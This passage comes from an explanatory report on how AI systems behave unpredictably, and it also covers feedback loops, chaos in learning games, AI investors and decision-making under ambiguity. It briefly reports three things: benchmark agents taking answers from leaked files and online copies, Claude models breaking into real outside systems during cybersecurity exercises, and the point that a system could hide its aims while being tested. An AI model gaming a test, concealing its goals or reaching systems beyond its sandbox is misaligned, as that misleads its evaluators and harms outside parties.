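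Some of the reasoning models' inconsistency in these tests may come from ordinary randomness rather than rounding. These models, which write out their working before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so the team left them on their makers' default settings. That could make recent models look less consistent than older ones that the team ran at a temperature of zero.

A model that always gave the same answer to the same question could still be unpredictable if rewording the question changed its answer. When the team reworded GAIA's questions without changing their meaning, GPT-5.5 kept about 91% of its original accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 88%. The worst of the 15 models kept 66%. Oddly, most of the models handled broken tools better than reworded questions.

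### Scattered errors and systematic errors

A model that fails half the time might give the same wrong answer every time to half of the questions, or it might get every question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure which kind of failure dominates, and whether this changes as models improve. Their method splits a model's error into two parts:

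error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets it right six times. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, the model's average is 0.6. A perfect record would average 1, so the bias is 0.4 and the squared bias is 0.16. Six scores lie 0.4 above the average and four lie 0.6 below it, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The squared bias and the variance add up to 0.40, the share of wrong answers.

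The model gets a second question right once in ten attempts, so the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. For these two questions it is 0.33 / 1.30, or about 25%. At 0% the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 100% its mistakes are entirely random.

For a programming benchmark, the team marked each test of the finished code this way. For multiple-choice questions, their main results use a logarithmic version of the split, which also counts the spread of wrong answers over several options as variance. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, from OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

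The clearest result is that the share of the models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about an AI's own attitudes. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly more scattered errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger versions reduced their bias much faster than their variance.

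Averaging several answers reduces scatter. In an experiment with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, the variance of the average was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and the bias did not change. For the question that the model gets right six times in ten, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06.

Separating scatter from bias helps anyone who has to catch the errors, because asking again reveals scatter but not bias. Suppose a user asks each of the two questions five times and trusts the answer only if all five agree. All five answers will be wrong about 1% of the time on the first question and 59% of the time on the second. If those wrong answers are all the same, the user will trust a mistake. An agent can't use this kind of check after it has sent a payment, and as Hägele and colleagues point out, many actions in the world can't be undone.

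### What the critics say

The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (Anthropic funded the paper's research through a fellowship programme) first objects to the paper's definition of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as almost completely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. By the same definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

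The worked example has the same problem. When answers are marked right or wrong, a model's incoherence on a single question equals the share of its attempts that are correct. If the model improves from six right answers in ten to nine, its error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and its incoherence rises from 60% to 90%. The model has improved, even though "incoherence" suggests muddled behaviour, so the measure makes sense only alongside the total error.

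One of the researchers replied below the post that "coherence" had caused confusion and that a phrase like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety, especially for AI far more capable than people. Hägele and colleagues then revised the paper, which now says "error-incoherence", and their summary, where they describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

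The post also argues that the paper emphasized the wrong results on model size. In most of the experiments that varied size, larger models made more consistent errors or about equally consistent ones. The revised summary seems a fair answer to this criticism, but the paper's abstract still stresses that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", which is true but easy to misread.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so the greater scatter in their errors after longer reasoning might come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the length of the reasoning. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by taking answers to the same question and splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly more scattered errors, and the two halves were about equally accurate.

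This helps, but another explanation fits the same data. A short argument may be able to support only one plausible wrong answer to a question, while a long argument can lead to any of several. The scatter would then be a property of the question, and any model that reasoned at length about it would show the same pattern. Separating the explanations requires controlling the length of the reasoning directly. When the team raised the models' reasoning budgets, the scatter fell slightly for most of them, which suggests that length as such isn't the cause.

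This dispute matters less to users than to theorists, because long reasoning goes with more scattered errors whichever explanation is right. But length is not much of a warning sign on a single question, since the long answers were no more likely to be wrong than the short ones.

The most serious disagreement is about what the results imply for future AI. The paper's abstract suggests that capable systems will sometimes cause accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. According to the critical post, experiments like these can't support that conclusion. The small models in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they lacked skill, not because they had the wrong goal. A system that hid its aims during testing would make few errors of either kind until the tests were over.

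Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where the right answer was known, which they say limits what they can conclude about open-ended or hidden goals. They also worry that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, bias will come to dominate as the model gets better at pursuing it. The experiments therefore give some evidence about how models of 2025 fail at tasks with a clear answer, but very little about whether a much stronger system would have a stable goal of its own.

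### When the test isn't what it seems

All of these forecasts assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. Rabanser and colleagues found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers without working them out. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, the benchmark's name appeared in the paths of attached files, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases, agents went straight to the online copies. The team fixed all three problems before publishing its final results. Otherwise, companies might have relied on success rates that no agent could repeat on questions without a published answer.

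The boundary around a test can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models broke into real outside systems, after a misconfiguration connected what testers called a simulation to the internet. The testers' forecast of what the models could reach was already wrong when the exercises began.

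## How does unpredictability spread when automated systems react to one another?

Testing an agent alone can miss how it will behave when it interacts with other automated systems. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, ran two identical copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and labelled what each wrote over 200 rounds. Running alone, each copy produced one type of output in about 4% of rounds. When one copy started reading the other's messages, it produced that type in about 25% of rounds, even though the messages it read were almost never of that type. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

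Automated decision systems can also affect one another without communicating directly. A bank's model changes the loan records that the next model is trained on, navigation apps send drivers onto the same roads, and trading programs react to price changes that other trading programs have just caused.

### Forecasts that change their own data

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes several such loops. If families learn that a model forecasts students' success partly from the number of books at home, they may buy books, and the number of books becomes a worse guide to success. Some schools forecast which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them, so they want the forecast to turn out wrong.

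Companies usually respond to changed data by retraining the model. But people then react to the new model, so the data change again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process reaches a stable point, which is a model that still fits the data best after people have reacted to it. Retraining settles if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ and β describe the loss function, which scores the model's errors. γ is the function's curvature, and the larger it is, the more sharply the score worsens as the settings move away from the best ones. β, the smoothness constant, limits how fast the function's slope can change as the settings or the data change.

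If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, at most 1/32 of the original distance remains after five rounds.

Suppose a bank forecasts the share of its borrowers who will default. If it forecast none, 10% would default. Each percentage point in the forecast raises interest rates enough to add half a point of defaults. The bank begins with a forecast of 10% and sees 15% default, so it raises the forecast to 15% and sees 17.5% default, and so on towards 20%. After five rounds the forecast is about 19.7%, and the gap to the stable point has shrunk from 10 points to 0.3. (If the bank scores its forecasts by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the ratio is just the sensitivity of 0.5.)

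Now suppose each point in the forecast adds 1.2 points to the default rate. The same retraining takes the forecast from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%. Each time the bank corrects its last mistake, it makes the next one bigger. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail to settle whenever the ratio is 1 or more, though it doesn't always. It can also fail if the loss function lacks curvature or smoothness, however weakly people react.

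A system can settle into a stable state that is still bad. At the stable point in the first example, the bank forecasts that 20% of borrowers will default, and 20% do, so its forecast is perfectly calibrated. But half of those defaults happen only because the bank expected them.

### A forecast that is wrong every day

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable point. It can be applied to a navigation service that forecasts whether a shortcut will jam. If the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, every driver stays away and the shortcut is clear. If it is lower, every driver takes the shortcut and it jams. A service that retrains on yesterday's traffic will forecast 100%, then 0%, then 100%, and be wrong every day.

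No sensitivity limit can hold here, because moving the forecast from just below 50% to 50% changes what everyone does. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. In Wisconsin's public schools, for instance, students whose forecast falls below a cutoff get extra help, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

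Their paper, which first appeared in February 2026, shows that a forecaster doesn't need the sensitivity condition if it randomizes. The forecaster first updates its model over many rounds with a "no-regret" method, whose average error ends up no worse than the best single model's, chosen with hindsight. It then draws one of those past models at random for each new forecast. However people respond, no single model would do much better on the data this mixture produces.

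Retraining on all past days, instead of only yesterday, is one such method when the loss function is curved enough. In the shortcut example it gives forecasts of 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, which approach the best available forecast of 50%. That forecast has a squared error of 0.25 instead of 1. For forecasts scored by squared error, Farina and Perdomo's bound on how much better any single model could do is about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

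The shortcut still jams every other day, because drivers avoid it when the forecast is exactly 50% and crowd onto it when it is 43%. The service no longer overcorrects for drivers' reactions to its forecasts, but a driver who sees a forecast near 50% knows no more than before about whether to take the shortcut.

Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that a stable solution can even be the worst one possible. But randomizing avoids the need to find a single stable model. When the ratio is above 1, that task is as hard as a class of problems that computer scientists believe no fast general method can solve.

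The result also covers several learners whose models affect one another's data. The earlier guarantee for that case required the square root of the sum of the squared ratios to be below 1. It would cover three banks with a ratio of 0.5 each, which gives 0.87, but not four, which gives exactly 1. Farina and Perdomo need no such limit, as long as every learner uses a no-regret method. But their mixture consists of whole past rounds, so the banks would all have to draw the same round to reproduce it, which competing banks are unlikely to arrange.

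### Two roads

Drivers can also upset a system by all correcting the same mistake at once. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, analysed a large population that chooses every day between two roads, each of which gets slower in proportion to its traffic. Everyone learns by a standard rule that makes a road less likely to be chosen the slower it was the day before. If x is the share of drivers on the first road today, tomorrow's share is

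x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b))).

The number b is the share at which both roads are equally slow, which here is also the best split for everyone. The number a is total traffic multiplied by how strongly drivers react.

Near the best split, each day multiplies a small deviation by 1 − a·b·(1 − b). The deviation dies out if a·b·(1 − b) is below 2 and grows if it is above 2. For two identical roads, b is 0.5, so the limit is a = 8.

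With a = 5, a deviation from an even split changes sides each day and shrinks to a quarter of its size. Doubling the traffic makes a = 10, and the deviation then grows by half each day. If 51% of drivers take the first road today, the share on the following days is 48.5%, 52.2%, 46.6%, 55.0% and 42.5%. The swings stop growing when the road carries about 85.5% of drivers one day and 14.5% the next.

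Suppose each of two roads takes 60 minutes when it carries everybody and 30 minutes when it carries half. At the best split, every trip takes 30 minutes. In the two-day cycle, most drivers spend 51 minutes on the crowded road while a few spend 9 minutes on the other. The average trip takes 45 minutes, about 50% longer than the best possible average, and with enough traffic it approaches double the best possible.

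This cycle is easy to forecast, but it is still harmful because the drivers' rule doesn't use the forecast. Any single driver who noticed the pattern could take the empty road every day, but if many did so, the pattern would change. A planner might not notice the problem, because each road carries exactly half the traffic on average over the year. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the average always equals the best split, no matter how much traffic swings from day to day.

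If the roads differ, heavy traffic eventually produces chaos. The table shows the formula's results for a road whose best share is 40% (b = 0.4), with a = 35, from two nearly identical starting points.

| Day | Share on the first road, starting at 20% | Share on the first road, starting at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 21% |
| 3 | 22% | 18% |
| 6 | 15% | 31% |
| 9 | 54% | 19% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.7% |

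A traffic count that was wrong by one percentage point would send the forecaster to the wrong road within ten days.

### More players, less chance of settling

The two-road model has one simple kind of interaction, and it becomes chaotic only with heavy traffic or strong reactions. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, asked how common chaos is across games in general. They generated games with randomly drawn payoffs that stayed fixed. The players played the same game repeatedly, scoring each possible action by what it would have earned in the past and choosing high-scoring actions more often.

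Two numbers describe how players learn. Memory loss, α, is the share of each old score that a player discards every round, and β is how strongly players favour high scores. Galla and Farmer had already found that two players with short memories tend to settle on fixed habits if their interests conflict. With longer memories and less direct conflict, their choices often cycle or become chaotic.

Sanders and colleagues found that each additional player makes it harder for learning to settle. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, learning settles only when α/β is above √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The ratio α/β compares how fast players forget with how strongly they react. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred, so a hundred players must forget about ten times as fast as two players who react equally strongly. When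 the players' interests conflict, the unstable region, where learning doesn't settle, grows without limit as players join.

The formula assumes that each player has a very large number of possible actions. Simulations can't get close to that, because a game with ten players and ten actions each needs a hundred billion random payoffs. Sanders and colleagues simulated two to five players, and the formula matched their results well for two players with 50 actions each, but less well for five players with four actions each.

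Real markets aren't randomly drawn games, and the results cover only one family of learning rules. But the simulated payoffs had calm and turbulent periods, as financial prices do. In some runs the players' choices looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. So an accurate record of such a system's past behavior may be a poor guide to what it does next, even when the game and the players' rules stay the same.

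### Identical investors with different expectations

Automated systems can react to one another by learning from past rounds. Language models can also reason about what others will do, and they don't always reach the same answer.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin from May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. Each investor holds shares in a mutual fund and decides whether to redeem them for cash. If the fund's investments are bad enough, it fails whatever the investors do. If they are good enough, it survives even if everyone redeems. In between, it survives if the investors keep their shares and fails if they all redeem, so the sensible choice depends on what the others will do.

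One kind of investor used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action and updates the estimate after each result. These investors all redeemed, even when the fund could have survived a full run.

Anand and colleagues explain this with the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing if there is a default, so staying is worth 1.8 on average. A learner that has this correct estimate but moves it halfway towards each new result will lower it to 0.9 after one default. If it no longer experiments, it will then always redeem and never discover its mistake. When all the investors learn this way, they all redeem together and end up worse off.

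The other kind of investor was a language model that received a description of the situation and reasoned about it. These investors never redeemed when the fund was strong. In the middle range they disagreed, even though they were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify, from the investors' written reasoning, what each expected the others to do. Some expected the others to stay and some expected them to leave. Economic theory allows both outcomes in this range, and nothing in the instructions favoured either.

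This is the same kind of inconsistency that agents show when they repeat a task, but here an investor's guess about the others also helps determine whether the fund survives.

*Ex Machina*, the working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues behind the bulletin, also concludes that different AI designs produce systematically different outcomes. It found that the less predictable investors did less damage. A regulator could have forecast perfectly that the Q-learners would run on a sound fund. The language models were harder to forecast in the middle range but caused fewer runs.

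Unpredictable individuals can add up to a predictable total, unless their choices are linked. If 1,000 investors each have a 40% chance of redeeming, independently, the number of redemptions will almost always be between about 370 and 430, and the fund can keep enough cash to cover them. If the same news sways all the investors at once, the number may be 0 or 1,000. Each investor is as unpredictable as before, but the fund now needs enough cash to pay everyone.

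In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that AI agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could amplify price swings in a crisis (Breeden, 2026). She noted that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

Anand and colleagues could make the language models agree by giving each one a private, slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's health. The readings differed, but they all described the same fund, so an investor who saw a good reading could infer that the others probably saw good readings too. The Q-learners ignored the readings because their choices depended only on their past payoffs. Agreement helps a fund only when the investors agree to stay.

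### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Automated trading systems set off one another's reactions in a real market long before language models could trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% for the day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed this "flash crash" in a joint report that September.

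At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, but they soon began selling the contracts on, often to one another.

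This created a loop in which the fast traders raised the market's volume by passing contracts back and forth, and the selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If volume doubled from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program's target doubled from 9,000 to 18,000, even if nobody new wanted to buy. In one 14-second period, the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

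At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then started to rise, although the program kept selling for several more minutes.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after unusually large price moves, a sensible precaution for each firm. When many of them paused together, few buyers were left. More than 300 securities traded at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, and some shares sold for a cent.

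The regulators' account may not be complete. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market by placing large orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. But the loop could occur without any malfunction in the selling program or the fast traders' systems. A test of the selling program on its own, in a calm market, would have shown that it did what its owner wanted.

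### Trading halts

The five-second pause is the best-known evidence for trading halts. It is encouraging, but it is a single case, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the pause.

Regulators can set a trading halt without forecasting which system will cause trouble, just as a factory can fence off a robot without predicting its movements. They only have to judge how large a price movement is too dangerous. But traders who know about the limit may rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall in share prices and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the first trading day, and again three days later, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of the end of the pause. Regulators then suspended the rule.

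Halts are more likely to work if something changes during the pause, such as buyers returning or traders checking a rumour. A pause would probably have little effect on the Q-learning investors, because their estimates would be the same when the market reopened. It could help language models if somebody gave them better information about the fund in the meantime. Anand and colleagues suggest that markets may need halts to curb runs by AI investors, and Breeden raised the idea of market-wide "kill switches" for faulty models, but neither gives test results for such measures.

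### Varied designs

If danger comes from systems that all react alike, a mixture of systems should be safer. The two-road model supports this when some drivers always take their usual road and are split between the roads in the best proportions. The remaining drivers then move less traffic when they switch, which has the same effect as a smaller a. With identical roads and a = 10, the cycle disappears if more than a fifth of the drivers never switch.

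These drivers help because they don't react, not simply because they are different. Chotibut and colleagues extended their results to mixed populations of drivers and still found instability. In the flash crash, the selling program and the fast traders followed very different rules, yet each one's behaviour triggered the other's.

The evidence from AI investors is more limited. The central bank's bulletin reports the Q-learners and the language models as separate groups, so a regulator can't learn from it how a market containing both would behave. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

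### Slower adjustment

Slower reactions have the strongest support in theory. If only a random share k of drivers reconsider their road each day, small deviations die out when k·a·b·(1 − b) is below 2. With identical roads and a = 10, this holds when fewer than 80% of drivers reconsider on any one day. For the chaotic roads in the table, the limit is about 24%.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that for any fixed strength of reaction, however weak, enough traffic will make the system unstable. A navigation app could therefore leave traffic stable in a test with 10,000 users but destabilize it with a million, even if its code stayed the same.

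Forgetting old results faster is a different remedy, and it works less well here than in the games with many players. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) added memory loss to the two-road model. If drivers discard half of their accumulated experience every day, the chaotic traffic in the table settles into a regular two-day cycle. The traffic becomes predictable, but on any given day nearly everyone takes the same road, and the average travel time is about 2.1 times the best possible, compared with roughly 1.8 times over the ten chaotic days.

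Forgetting also makes the roads unstable at a lower value of a. For identical roads, the limit falls from 8 to 6, because drivers with less memory put more weight on yesterday's jam. In the games that Sanders and colleagues studied, players change their habits in tiny steps, so they don't overshoot as drivers do, and forgetting makes their play more stable by pulling them back towards an even mix of actions.

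Slower reactions are a disadvantage when conditions really change. If a landslide closes one of the two roads and only 24% of drivers reconsider their route each day, about three quarters of those who normally use that road will set out for it again the next morning.

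## What is the difference between ambiguity and ignorance?

Under ambiguity, a road planner knows that a landslide could close a road, but not whether to expect one every ten years or every thousand. Under ignorance, the planner does not know everything that could happen. The road might close for a reason that nobody has thought of, so nobody has given it even a rough probability.

### Ellsberg's urn

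The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A firm selling something new has no such record. It may not know how likely the product is to fail, and it may not know all the ways it could fail. Knight's "uncertainty" can cover both problems.

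Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), isolated the problem of unknown probabilities with a thought experiment. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, but the player doesn't know how many are of each color. Somebody will draw one ball, and the player can choose among these bets.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
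|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | £10 | 0 |
| C | £10 | 0 | £10 |
| D | 0 | £10 | £10 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. They know that A wins a third of the time and D two thirds, whereas the odds of B and C depend on the unknown split. Experiments have generally confirmed this preference when people stand to gain money, though in some studies of losses most people preferred the unknown odds. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) think ambiguity and people's dislike of it are common well beyond the laboratory.

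No single set of probabilities fits these choices. Someone who prefers A to B must think red is more likely than black. C and D both pay £10 on yellow, so they differ only in whether they also pay on red or on black. Someone who prefers D to C must therefore think black is more likely than red.

The choices also break the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage had proposed as a rule for rational decisions. Under this rule, if two options pay the same in some case, that case shouldn't affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing under both A and B and £10 under both C and D, yet this change reverses most people's preference.

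### A range and a worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule in 1989 that does fit the choices. In the form given by Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, the value of a bet f is

V(f) = min Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), where the minimum is over all p in a set C.

Here s is an outcome (the colour of the ball), f(s) is what the bet pays in that outcome, and u is how much the player values that payment. C contains every set of probabilities that the player takes seriously. The player works out the bet's average value to them under each set and judges the bet by the lowest. If C contains only one set of probabilities, the result is the ordinary expected value.

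Let b be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and suppose the player values every pound equally. Bet A is worth £3.33 and bet D £6.67, whatever b is. Bet B is worth 10b, which falls to nothing if there are no black balls. Bet C is worth 10(1 − b), which falls to £3.33 if there are no yellow ones. So under the rule, A beats B and D beats C. The rule can produce both choices because it allows a different b for each bet, with no black balls in the urn for B and 60 for C.

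Sampling can shrink this range. Suppose the urn really holds 40 black balls and 20 yellow ones, and the player watches 100 draws, with each ball put back afterwards. If 44 are black, the 95% error margin for b runs from about 0.34 to 0.54. A player who uses this margin as the range will value B at £3.40, slightly more than A, and will still value D above C. The player now bets on black both times, and a single probability explains both choices. After 10,000 draws, the margin would be about 0.02 wide.

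Sampling from an urn works less well if somebody changes its contents between draws. Governments often face this problem because they introduce a given measure rarely, and in a somewhat different society each time.

### Something else in the urn

Suppose the player hears that the urn may also contain other things, so the next draw might be a green ball or a door key. The table of bets has no payoffs for those draws. The worst-case rule can't account for them either, because every set of probabilities in C divides the whole 100% among red, black and yellow.

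By drawing more balls, the player can still put a limit on how common unlisted things are. If they made up 3% of the urn, the chance of 100 draws without one would be about 5%, so after 100 ordinary draws the player can be fairly sure that they make up less than 3%. But the player still won't know what the unlisted things are or what they would do. A 3% chance of drawing something explosive is a good reason not to draw at all, even though the same chance of drawing a door key is harmless.

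The player stops being ignorant of the green ball when one is drawn or when somebody thinks of the possibility. Even then, the list of possible colors may be incomplete. Drawing a green ball shows the player that the old list was wrong, so they should probably trust the new list less than they trusted the old one before the draw.

### Revising probabilities after a discovery

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, distinguish three kinds of discovery. The first is a new outcome, as when Columbus planned for sinking, turning back or reaching India, and found a continent he hadn't considered. The second is a new action, such as recording sound, which nobody could previously choose to do. The third is a new link between a known action and a known outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the water bred the mosquitoes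 that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the water and the fever, but gave no probability to one causing the other.

Standard probability theory has trouble with new links because an event given a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Bayes' rule, the usual method for updating on evidence, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. The cybersecurity testers whose "simulation" turned out to be connected to the internet made a similar mistake. They knew that outside companies had computers and that an AI model could break into computers, but they had ruled out this model reaching those computers.

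Karni and Vierø also show how quickly a list of possibilities can grow. Suppose a government can close schools or keep them open, and either choice can lead to few or many infections. Each possibility specifies the outcome of both choices, so there are 2 × 2 = 4. If officials notice a third possible outcome, there are 3 × 3 = 9. If they instead think of a third action, such as opening schools on alternate days, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, because each of the original four splits in two.

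The next problem is how to revise the old probabilities. Karni and Vierø propose keeping their ratios the same. If a new outcome gets probability n, every old probability becomes

new probability = (1 − n) × old probability.

Suppose a ministry gives a 0.6 chance that a new tax will raise revenue and a 0.4 chance that it won't. Then a lawyer points out that the courts might strike the tax down, and the ministry gives this a probability of 0.1. The old probabilities fall to 0.54 and 0.36. The first is still one and a half times the second, as it should be, because the ministry has learned nothing about what the tax would do if it survived.

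The rule provides no source for the 0.1. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply its starting probabilities either, and that both can be inferred from a person's choices. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a ministry that is still deciding what to do.

### When a discovery changes the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, someone's partner claims to be working late but turns up at the best friend's house, and the person concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party, which the person hadn't considered. An affair now seems less likely compared with an innocent friendship, so the ratio of their probabilities has changed.

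For example, suppose that before the evening in question the person put the chance of an affair at 2%. A secret visit that evening would have a 50% chance if there were an affair, but only a 1% chance if the two were just friends, because the person can't think of a reason for friends to meet secretly. After seeing the visit, the person should compare 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 with 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, which makes an affair about as likely as not. Once the person knows that friends might plan a party, a secret visit between friends might have a 5% chance. The second product then rises to 0.049, and the probability of an affair falls to 17%, because the innocent explanation now accounts better for the same evidence.

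The same thing can happen when people merely split an old possibility into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a filmgoer who doesn't know whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy. The filmgoer realizes that the film's language may be easy or difficult, thinks the owner would choose something easy, and associates easy language with thrillers. The filmgoer now considers a thriller more likely than before, despite having received no news about the film.

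Defenders of the rule could say that in these cases the list first grows while the ratios stay the same, and then the person learns something that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because nothing new has happened for the person to learn from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process into two stages, and argues that philosophers need a theory of how the list changes before they can say how beliefs should extend to the new list.

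A forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the final numbers are the same however many steps it takes to reach them. Steele and Stefánsson accept that keeping the ratios may be right in limited settings, and the ministry's court case looks like one. If the new possibility had been that firms would move abroad to avoid the tax, the ministry should have reexamined its evidence on revenue. Scaling all the old probabilities down by a tenth would have left its revenue estimate too optimistic.

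Another approach is to put "something else" on the list from the start. The ministry could have begun with 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10 for anything it hadn't thought of, then moved part of the 0.10 to the court case when the lawyer spoke up. Steele and Stefánsson explain that several philosophers have proposed entries of this kind. "Something else" is hard to plan for because nobody knows whether it is good or bad. Karni and Vierø (2016) built a later model in which people hold beliefs about how likely they are to discover unknown outcomes, and also put a value on outcomes they can't yet describe. A treasury does roughly this when it keeps a general reserve, since it can't say what the money is for but expects that it will probably need it.

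### Three vocabularies

Other writers use the same words differently. In the textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa use "complete ignorance" to mean that the decision maker knows all the possible outcomes but nothing about their probabilities. In Ellsberg's sense, that is an extreme case of ambiguity, because the list of outcomes is complete.

Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, uses "ambiguity" in another sense. As *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* explains, Stirling classifies situations by how much people know about the possible outcomes and how much about the probabilities. The four resulting conditions are risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. Ambiguity here means that people dispute what the outcomes are or what they mean. In debates over genetically modified food, for instance, people disagree about whether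 to judge a crop by its effects on wildlife, yields, food safety or farmers' incomes.

| Situation | Term from here on | Luce and Raiffa's term | Stirling's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and probabilities both known | Risk | Risk | Risk |
| Outcomes known, probabilities known only within a range or not at all | Ambiguity | Uncertainty ("complete ignorance" if nothing is known about the probabilities) | Uncertainty |
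| People dispute what the outcomes are or how much they matter | A form of deep uncertainty | None | Ambiguity |
| List of outcomes incomplete | Ignorance | None | Ignorance |

These differences can lead to bad advice. An official who reads that a crop's effects are "ambiguous" might pay for more field trials. The trials would help if the problem were an unknown probability, as in Ellsberg's urn, but they would do little if people already agreed about the yields and disagreed about whether yields matter more than butterflies.

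### Can one set of probabilities cover every case?

Many statisticians and economists think that ambiguity needs no special treatment. On this Bayesian view, a rational person can always express uncertainty as one set of probabilities. A player with no reason to expect more black balls than yellow ones gives each colour a third. A and B are then equally good, and so are C and D, so most people's strong preferences in the experiment are a mistake. (Whether even weights are right when a model allows several futures is a harder question.)

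A Bayesian can still distinguish a well-supported probability of one third from a guess of one third, because the guess changes more with new evidence. Suppose one player knows that exactly 30 of the urn's 90 balls are black, while another thinks that every number from 0 to 60 is equally likely. Both give black a probability of one third. If eight of the next ten draws are black, with each ball put back, the first player will still say one third, but the second will move to about 0.58.

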